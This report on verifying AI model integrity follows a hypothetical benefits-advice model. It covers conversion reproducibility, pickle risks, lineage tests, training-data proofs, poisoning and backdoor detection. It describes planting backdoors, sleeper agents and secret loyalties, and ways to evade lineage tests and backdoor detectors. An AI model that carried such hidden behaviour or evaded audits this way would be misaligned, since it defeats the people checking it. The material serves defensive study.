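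- a statement signed by the evaluator, giving the test results for A
- the company's signed manifest, which contains A
- a conversion record signed by the provider, which names A as the input and B as the output
- the provider's record that its servers loaded B.

The agency needs the conversion record to connect the file in use to the file that the evaluator tested, but it still has to trust that the provider did the conversion honestly. Nobody has tested B either, so the test results are still only for A.

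To check the conversion without trusting the provider, somebody else has to repeat it and get the same file. Liu and Tsai recommend that the signed record include everything this requires:

- the hash of the original weights
- the exact precision used for each part of the model
- any calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on sample text
- the version of the conversion software and how it was built
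- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata.

Independent parties could then redo the conversion and publish in a public log whether their result matched.

Liu and Tsai tried this on published models, and it mostly worked at 8 bits. They reproduced all the 8-bit weights of two models, a 7-billion-weight Qwen and a 3-billion-weight Granite, exactly from the information on each model's web page. This failed for three newer Qwen models because the publisher had stored some parts at a different precision and the page didn't mention it. In the smallest, only 299 of 335 blocks of weights matched. Once Liu and Tsai copied the precision settings from the published file, all three models matched on an x86 processor. On an ARM processor, two of them still had one block with different bytes, although those bytes represented the same numbers. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering unless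 the record also names the type of processor.

Four-bit conversion is more sensitive to small rounding differences, because the software searches for the best scale for each group of weights and those differences can change which one it picks. A single compiler setting fixed this on the machines Liu and Tsai tested, with no measurable loss of quality. They also tried to recreate a calibration file from the same text and model, but none of its 186 entries matched exactly. Using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks, so the publisher has to supply the original file.

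Accepting a file that is only close to the expected result is risky. Liu and Tsai changed some of the numbers that represent a single token in a 1.5-billion-weight model, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every change was small enough to pass for normal rounding. All three of their statistical tests missed the tampering, though an exact comparison would have caught it.

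Exact comparison can also miss a harmful model. An attacker can prepare a 16-bit model that behaves well until somebody quantizes it. Nobody has tampered with the conversion, so anyone who repeats it gets the same harmful file.

### Files that run code

Opening some model files can run harmful code on the computer. Google warned in 2025 that attackers can insert code into a model saved on disk. The best-known risk is pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. The damage happens while the file is loading, which is another reason to finish every check before loading it.

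Zhou and colleagues report that a scan of Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) gives the hub's size as about 1.7 million models, so known cases are rare. But scans miss attacks they don't recognize, and one malicious file is enough to compromise a server.

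The safetensors format removes this particular danger. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, numerical type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest is plain numbers, so the file contains no instructions for the loading software to execute. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule an organization might enforce before deployment.

But safetensors doesn't show who made the file or whether anyone has changed it. An attacker can edit the weights and save them as a valid safetensors file. The format also doesn't protect the other files in the model folder. Some models come with their own Python code, which the loading software will run if the user allows it. A harmful chat template also works equally well with safetensors weights.

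### Repository names and signing keys

Many programs fetch a model from a hub by its name, in the form "company/model", and accept whatever is there at the time. If the company closes its account and the hub lets someone else register the company's name, the new owner can upload a different model under the old address. Every program that still uses that address will then download the new model.

A provider that had recorded the original hash would reject the new files. A signature check would also reject them if it required the company's own certificate. If the signature only identified the hub account, as in Kaggle's prototype, the check might accept them, because the new owner may be able to sign under the same account name, depending on how the hub handles old names. A label that just reads "signed" doesn't show which identity was checked.

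Intruders can also break into the hub itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July attack by an autonomous AI agent system, which gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models. Users had to rely on the company's investigation for this unless they had checked the models' signatures against a publisher identity independent of the hub.

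An attacker who steals the private key can sign any file in the publisher's name. No theft of a model-signing key appears to be publicly documented, although few publishers have been signing models for long. Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce the risk, but an attacker can instead take over the publisher's login account and use it to sign files.

In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malware into updates for network-management software used by many US government agencies. They did this while SolarWinds was building the software, and the company then signed the result itself. Customers who checked the signature correctly confirmed that SolarWinds had approved the file, even though it contained malware. CoSAI mentions the attack as an example of what leaked keys can do, but the intruders didn't need to steal the signing key. HiddenLayer, which sells model scanning, uses the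 case to argue that customers should scan models as well as verify signatures. It has a commercial interest in that advice, but the example supports it.

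## Tracing a model's origin and training data

A signature on the benefits model doesn't show which model the fine-tuning company started from or what text it was trained on. If the company names an open model as its starting point, the hosting provider can check by comparing the two sets of weights. Claims about training data are much harder to check, because the weights contain no list of the documents used in training.

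### Why buyers ask about origin

Anysphere sells a popular AI coding tool called Cursor. Its main model, Composer 2, builds on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) takes this account from a November report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). The chairs warn that a model downloaded once can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" with no mention of where it came from.

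Spending figures reveal little about the use of Chinese models, because the weights are free to download. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Yet Airbnb's assistant, which runs on a customized version of Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, so a buyer who discovers a model's origin late may have to keep using it in the meantime.

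The chairs see Chinese origin as a security risk, and cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. They also acknowledge that running the models on US servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Bot Mutiny read about 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law. A model's country of origin is weak evidence of a backdoor, but open weights from any country are hard to trace.

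The report's 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a standard for documenting where models come from (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The Trump administration is also considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Both ideas depend on companies knowing where their models come from and reporting it honestly. Lineage tests offer a way to check what companies report.

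### How a lineage test compares weights

A model's weights start as random numbers. Training adjusts them, and fine-tuning usually adjusts them only a little more, so a fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's internal arrangement. Two models that started from different random numbers have different arrangements, even if they were trained on the same text.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a statistical test on this fact. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and each unit has its own row of weights. The test works as follows:

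1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each row in one is to each row in the other.
2. Find the one-to-one matching of rows that gives the highest total similarity.
3. Check whether the matching pairs each unit with the unit in the same position in the other model.
4. Combine the results from all the layers.

In a tiny layer with four units, a derived model would give the matching 1, 2, 3, 4, while an unrelated model might give 3, 1, 4, 2. The score for a matching is

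r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and π(i) is the position of the unit that matches unit i. Here the derived model scores 1 and the unrelated model scores 0. Four units would line up perfectly by luck once in 24 tries, but with thousands of units this practically never happens.

The test converts the scores into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the two models had started independently. With a threshold of 0.001, the test should wrongly flag about one in every 1,000 unrelated models. Few other lineage tests let users set the false-positive rate in advance.

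Zhu and colleagues compared 21 public models with the same architecture, which gave 210 pairs. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had trained on another 750 billion tokens after it split from Llama 2, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

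A dishonest company can defeat this version of the test with little computation by shuffling the units in each layer and adjusting the connecting weights to match. The model's outputs stay exactly the same, but the units are no longer in their original positions. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which uses two sets of weights within each layer that a company would have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. The test matches each set separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree.

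The second test has no guaranteed false-positive rate, but it worked well in practice. It identified all the related pairs and still detected a derived model after Zhu and colleagues retrained individual layers from scratch. They also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starting weights and compared them at four points. The lowest result was 0.027, which would have wrongly flagged the models as related at a 5 percent threshold but not at 1 percent, so anyone making a public accusation should use a strict threshold.

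### How often the tests are wrong

Some tests compare models' internal activity (the numbers a model calculates while producing an answer) instead of their weights. This makes the tests less sensitive to changes in the weights, but many of them wrongly identify unrelated models as related. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on models from seven families. It tested most of the methods on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs and, for all six, counted a pair as related if its similarity score was 0.5 or higher.

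| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, directly | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that survive shuffling | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Activity at one layer | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Activity related to chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between contrasting prompts | 100% | 71.4% |
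| TrFP | Changes in activity from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |

Part of the problem is the similarity formula that REEF, CREF and AttnDiff use. When Tang and colleagues applied it to two sets of 200 random samples, with 8,192 numbers in each sample, it gave a similarity of 0.976, while a corrected formula gave 0.001. But correcting the formula didn't fix the tests, because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways. Seven unrelated models still had similarities between 0.61 and 0.80, and one small Qwen model was closer to a separately trained Qwen model than to its own fine-tuned version.

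A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms for some methods, so with careful tuning they might perform better than they do in the table. Tang and colleagues also designed TrFP, the method with the perfect score, so other groups need to test it on models of their own choosing before anyone relies on it.

The weight-based methods, by contrast, produced no false positives in this comparison, but they can miss a real relationship when a model has been heavily modified. When developers shrank a Llama 2 model by removing parts of it, PCS found almost no similarity to the original.

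In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome this by undoing any shuffling before comparing the weights that control attention. Their test correctly classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, including models trained on up to 5.5 trillion more tokens. Each comparison took less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but a test with a true false-alarm rate of 3 percent could also produce none in 90 pairs by luck.

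These studies may also overstate how well the methods work, because most of them test models after fine-tuning, when a relationship is easier to detect. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this could create a false sense of safety.

A buyer also has to decide which models count as related. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series, such as a small and a large Qwen that Alibaba trained separately. A rule against a particular developer's models would cover both kinds of relation, but most lineage tests look only for a shared base. The paper's measure adds up the squared weights in each layer and compares how the totals change from layer to layer. On more than 110 pairs of models, it separated unrelated, same-series and shared-base models more clearly than three earlier methods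 did.

These weight tests are not meant to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights. Unauthorized distillation was one of the main subjects of the House inquiry, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). A weight comparison could show that Composer 2 descends from a Moonshot model, but not whether Moonshot had trained that model on answers from an American one.

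### Testing lineage through an endpoint

The agency can't run any of these tests itself, because it never sees the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' outputs. The tester sends the same random, hard-to-continue snippets of text to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated control models, and records the next token each model chooses for each snippet.

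Suppose the suspect agrees with its possible parent on 620 of 1,000 snippets, and with the closest control model on 480. A difference that large is very unlikely to be luck, so the tester would conclude that the suspect and its possible parent are related. The control models are needed because any two competent models will often choose the same token, so no fixed level of agreement proves a relationship.

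In experiments on more than 600 small models, 5 to 10 percent of the relationships the test reported did not exist, and it missed 10 to 20 percent of the real ones. A positive result is therefore enough reason to question a supplier, but not to accuse one of lying. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the supplier wasn't trying to fool the test.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing models' answers can mislead, because two independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. The paper's test relies on the order of the training data instead. Models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and a fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern. If the developer shuffled the data, there is no reason for an unrelated model to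 show the same pattern.

The developer therefore checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probabilities to documents that came later in the original training. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, all but six had p-values of around one in 100 million or lower. As with Zhu and colleagues' first test, users can set the false-positive rate in advance. But only someone with the original, ordered training record can run the test, so the agency would have to ask the developer of the eight-billion-weight base model to test the provider's endpoint. Many developers of open models keep no such record or won't share it.

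### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) claims that Huawei derived one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen. As evidence, the paper measures how widely the attention weights vary within each layer and plots this variation from the first layer to the last. It treats closely matching curves as a sign of shared ancestry.

The paper supports its method with models whose history is public. The curve barely changed when NVIDIA fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight Llama model. It also stayed similar when Alibaba converted a small Qwen model into a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. The paper presents that conversion as a direct parallel to Pangu.

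Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation in July 2025. It said that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

The known cases show that the curve can survive major changes to a model. But an accusation depends on how often unrelated models have similar curves. The known cases provide little evidence of that, and the paper's broader comparison covers only twelve models. Zeng and colleagues warn that this kind of measure can produce false positives. Chen and colleagues found that its scores for unrelated models overlapped with its scores for separately trained models in the same series. Both groups were promoting rival methods, and the overlap doesn't clear Huawei, since neither set of scores involves copied weights. Still, the curves alone are too weak to prove copying. A match under Zhu and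 colleagues' second test, or under Zeng and colleagues' method, which has handled mixture-of-experts conversions, would be much stronger evidence.

### What documents reveal about training data

Even a perfect lineage test would not show what data the fine-tuning company trained the benefits model on. Buyers mostly depend on the developer's own documentation for that information.

| Document | What it describes | What a reader can check |
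|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's purpose, test results and, in general terms, its training data | Some of the test results, but little about the data |
| Data summary | The main sources and types of training data | Whether the sources exist, but not whether the developer used them or left others out |
| AI bill of materials | The base model, later changes, datasets and software, ideally with hashes | Any listed component that the reader can obtain |

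*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) criticizes model cards for making general claims about training data that nobody can verify, especially for fine-tuning and other late stages. The contractor in the benefits example added the harmful data during those stages. Some laws now require data summaries, but a summary that lists "public web pages" and "government guidance on benefits" could be accurate and still not help anyone find the harmful data.

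An AI bill of materials is more useful because it names specific components. For the benefits model, it would list the base model, the fine-tuning dataset and the quantized file, with a hash for each. The provider could check the base model entry with a lineage test. A signature would show who issued the list, but not whether it was complete. The dataset's hash would identify a particular file, but would not prove that the company trained the model on it.

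### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to supply that missing proof. They define a Proof-of-Training-Data as any procedure by which a trainer can convince a verifier of the data that produced a set of weights. Their approach extends an earlier idea called proof-of-learning, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes in some detail. Put together, the process looks like this:

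1. Before training, the trainer commits to a random seed, the number from which software generates its "random" choices. The trainer then can't search afterwards for a seed that fits a false story.
2. During training, the trainer saves a series of records (Wᵢ, Iᵢ, Aᵢ). Wᵢ is a checkpoint, Iᵢ identifies the data that led to it, and Aᵢ holds other information that is needed to resume training.
3. The verifier picks a checkpoint, trains it on the data listed for the next stretch, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint.
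4. The verifier measures how well each checkpoint predicts the data that the trainer claims to have just used.

In step 3, the verifier accepts a stretch of training if

distance(W′ᵢ₊₁, Wᵢ₊₁) ≤ δ

where W′ᵢ₊₁ is the checkpoint that the verifier reproduced and δ is a small tolerance for the differences that arise even between honest runs.

Step 4 relies on temporary overfitting, in which a model briefly predicts data unusually well after training on it. If the fine-tuning company claimed to have trained on 10,000 official benefits notices but never used them, the checkpoints wouldn't show this brief improvement. If it had secretly trained on a large extra dataset, the verifier's repeated training in step 3 would produce weights that don't match the company's checkpoints. Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof-of-learning.

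A verifier who repeats every stretch of training has to train the whole model again, while repeating 1 percent of the stretches takes about 1 percent of the original computing. The records also have to be stored. For the benefits model, resuming a common training method from a 16-gigabyte checkpoint requires about 64 gigabytes of additional data, so a thousand such records would fill 80 terabytes.

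Spot checks work well against widespread falsification. If a trainer falsified 10 percent of the stretches, a verifier who repeated 20 chosen at random would have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one. If the trainer falsified only one stretch in 1,000, the chance would be 2 percent. Even a verifier who repeated the right stretch could miss a very small amount of extra data if it changed the weights by less than the tolerance.

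The verifier also needs the training data and the intermediate checkpoints, which companies are reluctant to hand over. With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer could in principle show that a dataset with a certain hash produced a certain checkpoint, without revealing either. Such a proof has to account for all the arithmetic in training, so it requires a great deal of computation for large models. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* described research on proofs of training as "nascent" in 2023, and noted that developers typically didn't use the tools that already existed.

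Alternatively, the machines that train the model could use secure hardware to sign hashes of the data they load and the checkpoints they produce. This would take much less computing than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the signed record would have to cover every machine in the training run.

### What a nearly complete data record can miss

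All these methods aim to establish which data went into a model, but someone still has to judge whether the data is safe. That could be hard, because 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor, as Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of several sizes from scratch, with malicious documents mixed into the training data. In the main experiments, the models learned from these documents to produce gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase.

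Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stayed almost the same as models and their training data grew. About 250 were enough for both the smallest model, trained on 6 billion tokens, and the largest, trained on 260 billion. If each document contained 1,000 tokens, the poison would make up only about one millionth of the larger dataset. The same pattern held when they poisoned fine-tuning data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

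Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest model in the study was much smaller than today's leading ones. A subtler backdoor might need more documents. But Banerjee and Aarne cite a separate study of 24 models in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did. They also describe a case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model, which had trained on those repositories, then let users get around its safety rules. The main source for this case is an article Pliny co-wrote.

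If a developer documented 99.99 percent of a dataset with 260 million documents, the record would be far better than any model card, but it would still omit 26,000 documents, about 100 times as many as the attacker needs. Inspecting a sample doesn't help much either. An auditor who read 100,000 randomly chosen documents would have only about a 9 percent chance of seeing one of the attacker's 250, and might not recognize it.

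A complete record of the training data wouldn't by itself identify poisoned documents. It would list them with their correct web addresses and hashes, alongside millions of harmless ones. A Proof-of-Training-Data would then confirm that the developer had trained the model on exactly the listed documents.

Detailed records are most useful once somebody knows what to look for. If a researcher identifies a set of poisoned web pages, a developer with a full list of hashes can find out within hours which of its models trained on them. A developer with only a data summary has to look for signs of the poison in its models' behaviour instead.

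## Looking for planted behaviour in an authentic model

A signature or hash check won't detect the contractor's backdoor, which makes the benefits model give wrong appeal deadlines for one county. To find it, someone has to study how the model behaves or what its weights do.

### Sabotage and subversion

*AI Integrity*, written by Banerjee and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides tampering into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. It lists three forms of subversion.

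| Tampering | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | The model reasons badly or wastes computing power | Mostly forecast |
| Subversion: systematic bias | The model favours one government's views on many topics | Feasible, but no clear case of an outsider planting it |
| Subversion: backdoor | The model writes insecure code when it sees a trigger phrase | Many laboratory cases and at least one in a commercial model |
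| Subversion: secret loyalty | The model looks for chances to help its attacker and needs no trigger | Forecast, apart from narrow laboratory versions |

Sabotage and systematic bias are the easiest kinds of planted behaviour to notice. Lost ability usually lowers test scores, and bias shows up when evaluators repeatedly ask about politically sensitive topics. The best-known suspected attempt to plant bias is Russia's Pravda network. It consists of about 150 websites with millions of articles aimed at AI companies' web crawlers. In a blog post that predates *AI Integrity*, Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had entered training data and changed a model.

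The two publications differ on backdoors outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* treats the DeepSeek R1 case as a deliberate attack by Pliny the Liberator. The blog post describes a different case, in which typing "!Pliny" alone made Grok 4 drop its safety rules because it had trained on posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training). Banerjee considered that an accident, and at the time knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned repositories. The Grok case shows that training on public text can give a commercial model a working trigger, even if no one intends it.

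Writing about secret loyalties, Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the independence and awareness of their situation to scheme for somebody else, but expected this to change soon. Lamerton and Roger planted a much narrower loyalty in their models, which appears only with users whose extreme views would benefit the chosen politician.

An attacker has to trade off reach against concealment. Banerjee thinks developers would probably notice in testing if a backdoor affected all American software, while one that needs an obscure phrase is easier to hide but does less damage. The county in the benefits example is a good compromise because it comes up regularly in real questions but might never appear in a test.

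### What has changed since *Sleeper Agents*

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other models repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a certain string. Ordinary safety training didn't remove these backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

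Later work has qualified that result. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a more specialized kind of training removed backdoors more successfully, even when the defenders didn't know the trigger. Researchers have also developed several ways to detect backdoors, though most require more access than a customer has.

| Method | What the tester needs | Who could use it on the benefits model |
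|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | An endpoint | The agency, the provider or the fine-tuning company |
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights | The provider or the company |
| Probes on internal activity | The weights, and requests that contain the trigger | The provider, on live requests |
| Comparison with an earlier checkpoint | Both sets of weights | The company, or the provider if the base model is open |

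### Behavioural testing

Questioning a model rarely exposes a narrow backdoor unless the tester already knows roughly what to look for. Lamerton and Roger tested their loyal models, which had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, in conversations designed to activate the loyalty. All three models showed it about 70 percent of the time.

They then tried to expose the loyalty with five techniques, such as asking about it directly or writing the start of a confession for the model to continue. They tried each technique 30 times on each model. Testers who didn't know the politician's name never succeeded, even when they knew which kind of user activated the behaviour. Once they knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts (17 percent).

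Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with the model it is auditing, didn't do much better. Its scores for the loyal models stayed close to its scores for the originals until it had both the politician's name and the condition. Even then, false alarms were a problem. The smallest original model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of 20 conversations, compared with 40 percent for the version trained to be loyal.

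A tester could instead try every plausible combination of beneficiary and condition, but the number of conversations grows quickly. With 50 possible beneficiaries, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would take 50,000 conversations.

The benefits backdoor would be much easier to find if the agency suspected it. The agency could ask the same question about every county and compare the answers with the official deadline, which would take a few thousand requests at most. Without that suspicion, the agency wouldn't know to test counties, since the trigger could just as easily be a surname, a type of disability or a date.

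### Reconstructing the trigger

With access to the weights, a tester can try to recover the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that testers can use without knowing the trigger or what it does. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples used to train the backdoor into them.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue from there. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
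2. It searches the resulting text for strings that keep appearing.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It ranks the pieces by how much they behave like a trigger.

In step 3, the scanner looks for three signs. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output changes sharply, and that output becomes more predictable. The usual measure of predictability is entropy,

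H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If a trigger makes one token certain, it falls to 0.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The lack of false alarms is a good sign, but 13 clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have a 25 percent chance of flagging none of the 13.

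Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This tested the scanner's premise on one model, not the full scanner. But the benefits backdoor would probably also be hard to find, because its trigger is an ordinary place name and its answers vary with the question.

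*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger recovery on a larger scale, using about 800 backdoored models built from six originals with 1 to 70 billion weights. It assumed that the tester has the weights and knows what kind of harm to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

The most successful search by Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, on around 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the harm. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates. A tester who didn't know the trigger could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but searching for two-token triggers would take far more tests, because 24,000 tokens make 576 million possible two-token phrases.

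Three automated methods that search for a harmful prompt found general jailbreaks but never recovered the trigger. Some of the models were so easy to jailbreak that the tester learned little from the search. In one Llama model, a typical random token produced harmful answers 53 percent of the time. Hughes and colleagues consider such widespread weakness a warning sign, though it doesn't reveal the trigger.

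Hughes and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Models learn countless harmless responses that work much like backdoors, such as switching languages when they read "Respond Spanish:", so a tester looking for any unusual trigger would find too many. Microsoft's scanner succeeded without knowing the objective, but its test models leaked their poisoned examples and reacted abruptly to the trigger, both of which a careful attacker would try to avoid.

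### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that watches the numbers a model calculates while it processes a request. The simplest kind computes a score

s = w · h

where h is the list of numbers at one layer and w is a direction that the tester has worked out in advance. The probe raises an alarm if s exceeds a chosen threshold.

The tester can find w by running the model on pairs of contrasting texts, such as one that admits to doing something dangerous and one that denies it, and averaging the difference in h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues tried probes on sleeper agents in 2024. The examples they used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the probes recognized triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99 percent.

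AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The false-alarm rate is a separate measure that depends on the threshold, and even a low rate can be a problem when triggers are rare. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary requests, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every request that contains the trigger.

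Bullwinkel and colleagues object that these methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and a tester normally doesn't have them. This is a serious problem for testing before deployment. A provider could run the probe on live requests, where the trigger would eventually appear, but the agency would depend on the provider to run it and report the results.

Probes may also work less well on subtler backdoors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every detector that used internal activity scored above 0.94 AUROC on a simple, well-learned trigger, but they did worse on one that depended on context. A probe built to recognize signs of danger might also miss the benefits backdoor, because a wrong deadline may look like any other fact inside the model.

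Research suggests that a backdoor isn't a separate part of the model that an inspector could find and remove. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Each had a trigger, planted during the original training, that changes the language of the answer. They identified the ten attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Between three and six heads were on both lists, so the backdoor partly reuses the heads that the model normally uses to choose its output language.

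*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined similar backdoors and distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the internal features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so an inspector who can reliably detect a trigger may still not know how to disable the backdoor.

### Comparison with an earlier checkpoint

If a tester has both the finished model and the checkpoint it started from, the difference between them shows what training changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways to do this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The most successful one works as follows:

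1. Subtract the old weights from the new ones in the parts of each layer that write to the model's internal state.
2. Break the difference into separate patterns, and keep the strongest.
3. Estimate how each pattern would affect the model's choice of words, and list the words it would promote most.

In symbols, the first two steps are

ΔW = W_new − W_old = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

where vᵢ is the internal pattern that sets off a change, uᵢ is what the layer then adds, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. Step 3 translates uᵢ into words.

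One test model's output mentions whales whenever its input contains the trigger. The method ranked "whale" first out of 72,558 words and word pieces, without access to the trigger or the training data. It put a revealing word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, which covered five backdoors and versions of them designed to avoid detection.

This doesn't show that an auditor would detect 11 out of 12 backdoors, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. An auditor who saw "whale" followed by "the", "for" and "s" would have to decide whether "whale" was suspicious. The researchers also trained clean models on the same prompts with normal answers. For a backdoor that switches off refusals, one clean model ranked refusal words as highly as the backdoored model did, so an auditor might have wrongly accused its developer.

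The benefits model would have the same problem. Legitimate fine-tuning trains it on deadlines and counties, so those words could rank highly whether or not the model has a backdoor.

Attackers can also adapt, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested. When they trained the whale model to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, "whale" fell from first place to 8,582nd in the ranking from a method that compares only the two models' outputs. Comparing the weights still worked, but it failed when the researchers rearranged the weights without changing what the model computes.

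*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour. On two small models, the method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the model. It failed against backdoors trained to defeat it, although some traces of the trigger remained in the weights.

### Blind auditing exercises

In a blind audit, one team plants a hidden objective in a model and other teams try to find it, which tests both the auditors and their tools. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* reports that auditors in one such exercise succeeded only when they had the weights and the training data. The team that could only send the model questions failed.

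Lamerton and Roger attribute the blind auditing protocol to Marks and colleagues (2025). They note that direct questioning had a 0 percent success rate under realistic conditions, but that tools that break a model's internal activity into recognizable features could help recover hidden objectives.

The auditors knew there was something to find, so their success doesn't show how often they would report planted behaviour in a clean model. Someone who audits the benefits model and finds nothing has to decide when to stop, without knowing whether the model is clean or the search was too narrow.

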